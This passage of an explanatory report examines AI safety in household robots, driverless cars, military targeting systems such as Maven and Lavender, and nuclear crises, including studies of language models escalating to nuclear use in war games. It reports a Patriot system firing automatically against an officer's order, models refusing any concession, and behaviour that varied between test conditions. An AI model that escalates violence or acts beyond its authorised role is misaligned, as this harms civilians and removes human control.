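| The arm swings into someone | Make the blow lighter | Prevents it, if the sensor sees the person |
| The robot drives towards stairs | Help slightly | Prevents it, if a sensor points at the floor |
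| A humanoid trips beside a child | Help little, because its weight does the damage | May make it worse, because a humanoid without power falls over |
| The robot pours bleach into a drinking glass | No help | No help |
| The robot tidies away someone's walking frame | No help | No help |

Pouring bleach takes no more force than pouring water, so a controller that measures only force and distance cannot distinguish them. Feng and colleagues argue that developers should check each planned action against physical limits and its meaning, and keep hardware that can block a command if both checks fail. Even then, protection against bleach depends on the model or other software recognising it.

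Tight limits also rule out some of the jobs people most want done. A robot that can lift a patient out of bed is strong enough to injure him. Care homes may therefore have to rely more on the model's judgement than warehouses, where a fence or a slower arm often prevents injuries.

### What small failure rates add up to

A robot that rarely makes an error on any one step can still fail often at long tasks. Suppose clearing a kitchen takes 100 steps, and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and the robot never recovers from one, it finishes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish 95% of the time, it would have to average no more than about one error in 2,000 steps.

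Robots finish many more jobs when they can recover from errors. A robot that notices and repairs nine errors in ten has only one lasting error per 1,000 steps and finishes about 90% of the time. This is one reason to put a capable language model in charge, since it may detect that the plate has slipped and try again. The 90% figure assumes that errors are independent, but a dirty camera can spoil every step of one job and none of another. For the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more jobs flawless, though the failed jobs tend to have more errors.

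Most failed steps, such as dropping a spoon, are harmless, and a robot that completes only 37% of its jobs may never hurt anyone. Serious failures therefore need to be counted separately. If a robot has one serious failure in 10,000 hours of work, a family that uses it for ten hours a day would expect one in 1,000 days, or nearly three years, and might well call it reliable. But 100,000 such robots, each working ten hours a day, would average 100 serious failures a day.

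Testing for rates this low takes a long time. If the true rate is one serious failure in 10,000 hours, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is about *e*^(−*T*/10,000), which falls to 5% when *T* is 30,000. So a maker needs roughly 30,000 hours without a serious failure to be fairly confident that the true rate is below that. A hundred robots could do that in a month, at ten hours a day. Cutting the fleet's failures to one a day would require a rate of one in a million hours, and the same hundred robots would need more than eight years to show it. A software update during that time could make the earlier hours a poor guide to the new version. *Butter-Bench* gave each model 30 short runs, which is enough to show that the models often fail to deliver butter but far too few to measure rare accidents.

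### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have come closest to producing such evidence. Researchers at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles driven by its cars with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the human figures are estimates because drivers don't report every crash. Still, differences this large are hard to explain away, and they show that a machine in a closed loop can be safer than the people it replaces.

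The record provides less evidence about deaths. American drivers are involved in about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than one death would be expected in 56.7 million miles of human driving. Waymo's cars have driven much further since then, but comparing death rates requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

There are good reasons to doubt that a household robot would do as well. A car has only a few controls, mainly steering, braking and acceleration. Waymo maps its streets in detail before it offers rides, chooses which cities to enter and has staff who can advise a car remotely when its software can't work out how to proceed. Roads also have lanes, signals and rules that most people follow. A kitchen has none of these, and its owner moves things around without telling the robot. Anyone who tried to list everything a household robot must never do would soon run into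 the problem that Sharrock and colleagues had with the stairs.

Stopping is usually a car's safest response to trouble, but the car can still cause harm by what it does next. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a Waymo competitor. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, which might have been sensible after a different crash but dragged her about 20 feet.

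Outsiders know about the crashes partly because companies have to report them. Since 2021, the American road-safety regulator has required the makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes, and it fined Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its reports. Waymo also publishes its mileage, which lets other people work out a crash rate. A home robot that scalds someone may leave no public record except in a hospital's files, and nobody outside the company would know how many hours its other robots had worked safely. There is also no obvious human standard for home robots, because nobody counts how often people make mistakes like pouring bleach into the wrong glass per hour of housework, whereas police forces have counted road deaths for about a century.

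## What goes wrong when AI selects targets?

No public body counts the strikes in which targeting software picked the wrong person or building, as regulators do for driverless car crashes. Outsiders know about such errors from leaks, journalists' interviews and a few accident inquiries. Most of this evidence concerns decision-support systems, which propose targets to people, rather than autonomous weapons. Someone usually had the authority to stop the attack but too little time or information to see why they should.

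### From the sensor to the strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a lorry loaded with irrigation pipes in a farmyard. Image-recognition software labels the lorry a rocket launcher, with a confidence score of 87%. A second program puts it near the top of a target list, because launchers soon drive away, and suggests a drone that can reach it. An officer looks at the label and a small picture, then approves the strike. After the drone hits the lorry, the next satellite image shows a burnt-out vehicle, and the software records a destroyed launcher.

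An error can enter at any of these steps. The photograph may be a week old. The score of 87% means little unless someone has checked how often such labels are right on similar images. When launchers are rare, most alarms from even a good detector can be false. If the ranking program receives only the label, the officer who reads its list can't see how uncertain the label was. A child may climb into the cab after he approves the strike. The damage report then records a farmer's death as a success, and training the next version of the software on such reports will make the same mistake more likely.

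The software can also recognise an object correctly and still select the wrong target. It may identify a long building with a yard in a satellite image, but rely on a years-old database entry for whether soldiers or schoolchildren use it. Better image recognition won't correct that entry unless someone compares it with the image.

With an autonomous weapon, the software also takes over the officer's step, so nobody can reject the lorry after launch. There is little evidence about how such weapons perform in combat. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but did not say whether the drones had killed anyone.

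### Mistaken objects and enemies who adapt

Maven, the American system that marks possible targets on a shared map, correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Air Force Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and image recognition has probably improved since then. The figures measure how accurately the software labels objects, not how often strikes hit the wrong target.

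Selecting targets with AI is difficult partly because war keeps producing things that weren't in the model's training examples. EFF, an American digital-rights group, warned in a 2018 white paper that image classifiers can't detect when an object is unfamiliar and estimate their own certainty poorly. Newer models recognise far more kinds of object, but enemies are able and motivated to keep inventing new disguises.

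Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how Marines fooled a robot trained to detect people. Engineers spent several days training the robot's camera system by having Marines walk around it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted across the open ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. A human guard would have spotted them immediately, but the system had learned to recognize people from how they look when walking.

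Ukrainian forces face more serious versions of the problem. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". Missed tanks can indirectly endanger civilians, because they tempt operators to lower the confidence score at which the software raises an alarm. A lower threshold finds more of the hidden tanks but also flags more tractors.

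Deception can also make harmless things look like targets. EFF cites a turtle whose markings led a vision system to identify it as a rifle. An army could use the same trick to make the enemy waste missiles on decoys, or to provoke a strike on civilians that would disgrace the attacker. Someone with access to the training data could plant false examples, a method known as data poisoning.

### Trusting the machine

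A person who reviews the software's proposals should catch some of these errors, but automation bias makes this less likely. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of events, while those with a reliable but imperfect aid responded correctly to 59% of the events that the aid failed to report. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong advice when the gauges contradicted it.

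In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the former Pentagon official Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with no experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This bias levelled off with further experience. The participants were members of the public, so officers may behave differently, but the result suggests that a short training course could do more harm than good.

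The Patriot, an American air-defence system, showed how automation bias can kill people in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The system's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one and recommends which to shoot down. In 2003 that software followed rules written by engineers rather than using a neural network.

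On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado returning to its base as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew thought a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, the Tornado's electronic identification wasn't working, and the battery had poor communications with the rest of the air-defence network. The crew's training had also encouraged them to react quickly and trust the system.

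Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy Hornet after classifying it as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, not to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officers thought the system was on the approval rung of the ladder of reach, but it was set to the supervision rung.

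A 2005 US Defense Science Board review of the Patriot's performance found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews learned to trust its software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks the Patriot was designed to meet. In Iraq, however, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so almost everything in the sky was friendly.

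These inquiries are unusually good evidence because investigators had the equipment, the records and surviving witnesses. They are little help in estimating how often a modern neural network misidentifies an aircraft. But better software would not remove the difficulty the Patriot crews faced. If a system is right 999 times out of 1,000, its operators get little practice at disagreeing with it, and they may have stopped looking for errors by the time one occurs.

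### Twenty seconds per target

Suppose a program recommends 1,000 people as targets and 90% of them are correctly identified. The other 100 are errors. If a reviewer catches half of those, 50 people remain on the list by mistake.

How many errors the reviewer catches depends largely on how long he spends on each file. Suppose he finds half of the remaining errors with every five minutes he spends per file, so that out of 100 errors, 100 × 2^(−*t*/5) remain after *t* minutes per file. The five-minute figure is illustrative, and real reviewers may do better or worse.

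| Time per recommendation | Errors that get through | Reviewing time for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 95 | 5.6 hours |
| 1 minute | 87 | 17 hours |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 83 hours |
| 10 minutes | 25 | 167 hours |
| 20 minutes | 6 | 333 hours |

If a person approves each target after a 20-second review, the process satisfies a rule that requires a human in the loop, but it is hardly safer than having no reviewer. Careful review takes about 20 minutes per target. A commander who wants the list today can see how much delay that would cause, but he may never learn which people were listed by mistake.

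Extra time helps only if the reviewer can consult something that the software didn't use. Suppose 30 of the 100 errors come from a false database entry that the reviewer also relies on. Even at 20 minutes per file, about 34 errors would get through, and more time wouldn't reduce the number below 30.

Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system, describe a process close to the top row of the table. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 men as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers said the army had approved this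 use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that the system was right about 90% of the time.

If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. According to the officers, these included police and civil-defence workers, people who shared a name with a militant, and people who had a militant's old phone. Checking that the target was a man would have caught these errors only if the phone's new owner was a woman.

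The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, because the officers were anonymous and the army has not released the records. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, points out that the public has seen no evaluation of Lavender or of Gospel, another Israeli targeting system. It wants a moratorium on military AI until independent evidence shows that such systems are safe.

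The institute also holds the two systems responsible for massacres of civilians. Even if the officers' accounts are accurate, the software's share of that responsibility is hard to determine. The officers said their commanders allowed strikes that would kill 15 or 20 civilians to reach one junior militant, and often attacked men at home with their families. Families would have died under those rules even if every name on the list had been correct. But Lavender may have made the rules much deadlier, because an army that finds its targets by hand would run out of names sooner.

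### One mistake in every weapon

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre argues that people who compare humans and machines by their average error rates overlook how the errors are distributed. Like the cameras at the two hundred depots, weapons that run the same software will tend to repeat the same mistake until someone intervenes. Scharre warns that, in the worst case, a whole fleet could attack its own side.

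Suppose a force carries out 1,000 attacks a day. If 1,000 soldiers each choose one target, with an independent 1% chance of error, the force will make about ten wrong attacks a day, and a day with more than 25 would be very rare. Now suppose software chooses the targets and makes no errors on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day the enemy or the weather creates conditions it always misreads, and all 1,000 attacks are wrong. The average is still ten wrong attacks a day. But the force using soldiers can investigate its errors one at a time, while the force using software may have attacked 1,000 wrong targets before anyone reads a damage report.

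A month-long test of targeting software would probably miss the rare day when it fails badly, so the software would appear perfect. An enemy who discovered what the software misreads could also cause that failure at the worst moment.

Human errors aren't fully independent either. Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same software, and soldiers who hear the same false briefing will tend to attack the same wrong building. Engineers who find a fault in shared software can correct it everywhere in one update, whereas an army would have to retrain its soldiers one unit at a time. How much this helps depends on how quickly someone notices the fault. Attacking in small waves and checking the results after each would limit the damage, but it would also give up some of the speed that armed forces want from the software.

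Decision-support systems can spread errors in the same way. If every headquarters uses the same target database, a false entry reaches all of them, no matter how many officers review the list.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The provincial governor said it hit an hour after the bombing began, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. People soon suspected that AI had selected the school, because American forces were using Maven in the war.

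There is little doubt that the United States fired the missile. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two American officials who said that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. But the Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted the blame nor released the findings.

The reports also agree that old information contributed to the error. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and in 2013 both were part of one compound. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a separate intelligence tool, but the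 official database used for the strike list did not include it.

The targeting platform warned its users that some records were out of date. According to CNN's sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen), senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. Analysts had been updating records before the war, but they began with mobile and more threatening targets and had not finished. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that Central Command, which ran the operation, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. If these details, which come from anonymous sources, are right, people overrode a useful warning from the software, which is the opposite of automation bias.

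It is less clear what the planners thought they were attacking. Officials told The Washington Post (2026) that they had mistaken the building for an arms depot, and one person familiar with the strike said there was "some confusion on why it was on the target list". A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true of a compound with several buildings, but no published record confirms either.

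Accounts conflict on what role AI played. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common kind of human mistake. They said that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that the causes included over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

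The officials who spoke in March did so less than two weeks after the strike, when the investigation was unfinished and they had reason to protect a favoured programme. The later finding therefore deserves more weight, but "over-reliance" could mean several things. Planners may have accepted a list because software had compiled it. They may have assumed that MARS, a newer database that uses AI, had already corrected the old records. Or the software may have helped them produce targets faster than analysts could check them, in which case AI could have contributed to the school's destruction without misidentifying anything. For example, if analysts can re-check 500 records before a war begins, a list of 600 leaves 100 unchecked, while a list of 3,000 leaves 2,500.

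No public evidence shows that an AI model chose the school. Nor has any public inquiry ruled it out.

The UN mission considered whether those responsible had done enough to verify the target, regardless of the software they used. In September 2026 it reported "reasonable grounds" to believe the attack was a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal court's. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes its conclusion that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

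The Pentagon's own investigation could answer the question about AI. The Straits Times reported that the officer in charge submitted a first version in April, but that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. No final decision had been made. Cohen found that the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes.

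### Would people make fewer mistakes?

Defenders of AI targeting can point out that armed forces made errors like this long before they had AI. In May 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. In August 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul followed a white car for hours, convinced that its driver was a terrorist, then fired a missile that killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

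Software might have prevented some of these deaths. A program doesn't get frightened or tired, and it can compare every target with every available record, which no staff has time to do. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any site where the records disagree. Such a check might well have flagged the school in Minab. Checking targets is also a much safer use of AI than proposing them, because a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of an analyst's time. But the commanders in the Minab case reportedly ignored the warnings they had, so another would have helped only if they couldn't have dismissed it without checking.

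An experiment could help show whether AI makes fewer mistakes overall. Researchers would assemble several hundred target files that they already knew to be right or wrong. They would assign the files at random to officers alone, software alone or officers using software, and give every group the same information and deadline. They would then count the wrong targets each group approved and the real ones it missed. Some of the files should involve old records, bad weather or deliberate deception, because testing only easy cases would hide the failures that matter most.

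The trial would not need to be very large. About 435 files in each group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5%, by the usual statistical standard. Failures that affect a whole fleet once in a hundred days would be much harder to measure this way.

No public study has made this comparison. The Maven figures come closest. Human analysts did much better than Maven at labelling objects, but the figures don't cover other tasks or analysts working with Maven's help. Lavender's reported 90% came from a check of the machine's choices, with no figure for officers who chose targets without it. Armed forces may have run better tests in secret. Records from real wars are a poor substitute because attackers often don't know whom they killed and may count any dead man as a fighter.

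A fair comparison would have to include the number of strikes as well as the error rate. If software cuts the share of wrong strikes from 10% to 5% but lets an army carry out 1,000 strikes instead of 100, the number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 50. Defenders of the software could reply that the extra strikes might save lives by ending the war sooner. Whether they would depends on how the enemy responds, which no test of targeting software can measure.

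## Would AI make a nuclear crisis more dangerous?

No government has announced that it lets an AI system launch nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven nuclear-armed states that have promised, in some form, to keep people in control of the decision to launch. The other two nuclear-armed states are Israel and North Korea. But leaders who make the decision themselves still rely on warning systems, forces in the field and advice. AI could raise the danger through any of these, by reporting an attack that isn't happening, fighting faster than leaders can intervene, or recommending force.

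### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Satellites watching American missile bases had picked up what looked like the flare of rocket engines, and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. A missile would take about half an hour to arrive, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had to decide what to tell his superiors.

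Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He later explained that a real surprise attack would have involved hundreds of missiles rather than five, that he didn't trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar showed nothing. He also admitted he had been far from certain. Investigators eventually attributed the alert to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov used his knowledge of how many missiles a sensible attacker would send, which a satellite image can't show. Nobody can know whether he prevented a nuclear war, as people often say he did, because he had no power to launch missiles and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation.

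A modern AI system could probably take that into account, and it might recognise sunlit clouds as well. It could also give leaders more time to think by comparing several sensors. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers have to train and test on simulated ones, and false alarms tend to come from things nobody thought to simulate. We would learn little by asking today's language models what they would have done in Petrov's place, because their training data almost certainly includes his story.

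An alarm also becomes more convincing in a crisis. Suppose officers put the chance of an attack on an ordinary night at one in 10,000. Their satellites would detect any real attack but also give a false alarm one night in 1,000. An alarm would then have about a 9% chance of being real. In a crisis, the officers might put the chance of an attack at one in 100, which would make the same alarm 91% likely to be real. If they have overestimated the danger, they will believe a false alarm just when their leaders are most ready to act on it. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

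The usual protection against a false alarm is a second kind of sensor. If a radar also reported missiles on the ordinary night, and its false alarms were just as rare and had unrelated causes, the probability of a real attack would rise from 9% to 99%. However, if one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data and makes the same mistake with each, their agreement adds almost no evidence. The officers would believe an attack was 99% likely when the probability was still about 9%. Automation bias would make it harder for them to doubt a system that had been right for years.

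### Forces that answer each other

Automated forces could create a crisis even if every warning system worked. Suppose two navies have armed drones patrolling the same strait, and each side's drones are set to answer any attack with 1.5 times the force. If a fault made one drone fire, the twelfth reply would be about 130 times as strong as the first shot. Staff officers who took six hours over each reply would need three days to reach that level, and somebody would probably call it off, but software that replied in ten seconds would reach it in two minutes.

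Pricing software has already done something similar. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set each one's price from the other's. One charged slightly less than the other, which charged about 27% more than the first, and the price of a textbook on the biology of flies reached $23.7 million before anyone intervened. Stock exchanges guard against such spirals by halting trading. During the American market crash of 6 May 2010, a five-second halt in one futures market was enough for prices there to start recovering, but no comparable authority can stop two navies at once.

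Fighting of this kind becomes a nuclear danger when it damages something that nuclear forces depend on, such as a warning radar or a communications satellite. A government that loses a radar in the first two minutes has to guess whether the other side is blinding it before a nuclear attack. Armed forces could reduce this risk by letting software intercept incoming weapons but requiring a person to approve any strike in return, since an interception gives the other side's drones little to retaliate against.

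Automation can also reduce the pressure on leaders to launch quickly. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, which would let a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the links to Moscow had failed. Leaders who are sure their forces would retaliate after an attack have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, but retaliation then depends partly on sensors. Governments may still find such systems attractive. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave less to human choice.

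### Models in war games

Researchers have studied the danger of bad advice by having language models play war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put models in charge of eight imaginary countries that could do anything from signing trade deals to using nuclear weapons. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or a nuclear strike.

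In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' overall choices resembled the experts', though the models could be more aggressive. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or sociopaths made little difference. The game had no nuclear options. Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies, so the results are mainly useful as history.

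Payne, of King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair of models played six, and each model played one against a copy of itself. The two sides in each game led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

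The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Whoever took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Twelve of the games also had a deadline, after which the side holding more territory won. Each model played 14 sides in all, counting both sides when it played itself:

| Model | Reached "limited nuclear use" or higher | Threatened a strategic strike or went higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
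|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

At least one side reached "limited nuclear use" or a higher rung in 20 of the 21 games. Payne describes this as near-universal nuclear use, but two of the higher rungs are only threats to destroy cities, so the models may have used nuclear weapons in fewer than 20 games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even a symbolic one, however badly it was losing.

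In the simulations, nuclear threats seldom made a rival back down. Opponents reduced their level of force after 25% of all nuclear-level actions. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) presents the 25% figure as the response to nuclear use, but it also covers alerts and threats. When a model went as far as "limited nuclear use" or beyond, Payne gives the share of cases in which opponents reduced their level of force as 18% in one place and 14% in another.

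GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and mostly avoided nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it won six of eight and reached at least "limited nuclear use" every time. A safety test that used only scenarios without a deadline would have made it look much more restrained than it was.

### Did the rules make the models fight?

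Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. The more forceful side gained territory, which determined the winner, and civilian deaths carried no penalty. Threats against cities also counted for more once either side had used a nuclear weapon. Some of the instructions encouraged escalation too. In one scenario, they described an enemy about to launch and included the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." A person trying to win under those rules might also have used nuclear weapons.

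The rules don't fully explain the models' behavior. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself under the same scoring, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. A single alarming scenario also doesn't easily explain why the models refused to make even symbolic concessions, because they refused in all seven scenarios.

The headline about all-out war is weaker. In Payne's simulation, each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally going one to three rungs higher than the model chose. At 10%, a game with 20 such actions has an 88% chance of at least one accident, and 86% of the actual games had one. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower rung both times, and each game ended before either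 side could respond to the mistake. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. This makes the models look less reckless, though real crises have accidents too.

The effect of deadlines is also uncertain. Games with and without deadlines used different scenarios, and the one about an imminent attack had a deadline, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the stakes rather than the deadline. Payne acknowledges this. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

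Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to calling such experiments war games. Officials use war games to study how people think under pressure, whereas models playing each other provide data only about models. Panda and Reddie think the models' aggression may come from the training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Governments' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

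This is a strong objection to using the games to predict what presidents will do, but a much weaker one to using them to assess safety, because an official who asks a model for advice needs to know how that model behaves. If Panda and Reddie are right about the cause, the aggression could also appear in real advice.

Jensen and colleagues, from the research institute CSIS and the company Scale AI, provide a useful check because they tested GPT-5.2 and seven other models very differently. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about escalation in which the models recommended one of five actions to a real nuclear-armed country, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of every question five times. Each recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers and nuclear threats in between 8% and 22%.

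Part of the gap between this result and Payne's comes from counting whole games rather than single answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gives two players roughly 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it, so a rate that seems low for a single answer can still be dangerous over a whole crisis. But 47% is far below Payne's 20 games in 21, and his scoring and prompts probably account for much of the rest.

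The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and it gave a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 24%. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. They also cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

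Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same choices as the models, so we can't tell from their results whether a model would be a worse adviser than a general. Lamparth's study compared models with experts, but left out nuclear weapons. A better experiment would give one nuclear scenario to experts, to models and to experts with a model's advice, and would count civilian deaths as a loss. The results for experts with advice would matter most, because governments are more likely to use models as advisers than to put them in charge. No experiment can have real stakes, and human players also know that nobody will die, but they still bring fear and conscience to their decisions. Payne suggests that the taboo against nuclear use may rest partly on fear.

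### What the promises and laws cover

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known promise about AI and nuclear weapons when they met in Peru in November 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. But the White House said at the time only that the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which would permit AI in much of the command system. The statement also provided for no inspections or penalties. It was still an achievement, because at talks in Switzerland earlier that year the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical.

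Congress adopted a similar principle in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy rather than a ban. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy went further by promising a human in the loop for actions critical to both informing and executing the president's decision, but a later administration can replace such a review.

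The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer rule in June 2026. Its draft of the next defence authorisation act would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The clause is part of a wider set of rules on military AI, and it would become law only if both chambers passed it and the president signed it. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would also ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee left that ban out of its draft.

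A ban on launch decisions applies to the last of several steps:

| Step | What an AI system could do | Would the committee's clause ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Classify sensor readings as a missile launch | No |
| Assessment | Estimate whether the attack is real and who is responsible | No |
| Planning | Choose targets and rank the possible responses | No, though Gillibrand's bill would ban the choice of targets |
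| Decision | Order the launch | Yes |

Suppose software reports a 97% chance that missiles are on their way, and another program gives the president three options, all of them nuclear strikes. He has six minutes to decide and picks the smallest. A person has made the decision, as the law requires, but both his belief that an attack was coming and the options he chose from came from software.

Extending the ban to warning systems has a drawback, because it would also exclude software that could recognise sunlit clouds. A rule could instead require that a warning come from two sensors, with no single model interpreting the data from both, that officers see the readings as well as the system's conclusion, and that every list of options include waiting. Such rules would probably have helped Petrov more than a ban on AI launch decisions, which would have made no difference to him.

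AI could also make a crisis more dangerous by helping a country find its rival's missiles. Countries put missiles on lorries and submarines so that no enemy can destroy them all in one attack. If a rival's satellites and AI can find 60 of a country's 100 mobile launchers, 40 would survive an attack and could retaliate. If they can find 98, only two would survive, so the country has a reason to fire early in a crisis rather than risk losing nearly all of them. It might do so even if the rival has no plan to attack. Gillibrand's ban might not prevent this, since ordinary military software that searches for launchers would gather much the same information.

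### A channel for AI accidents

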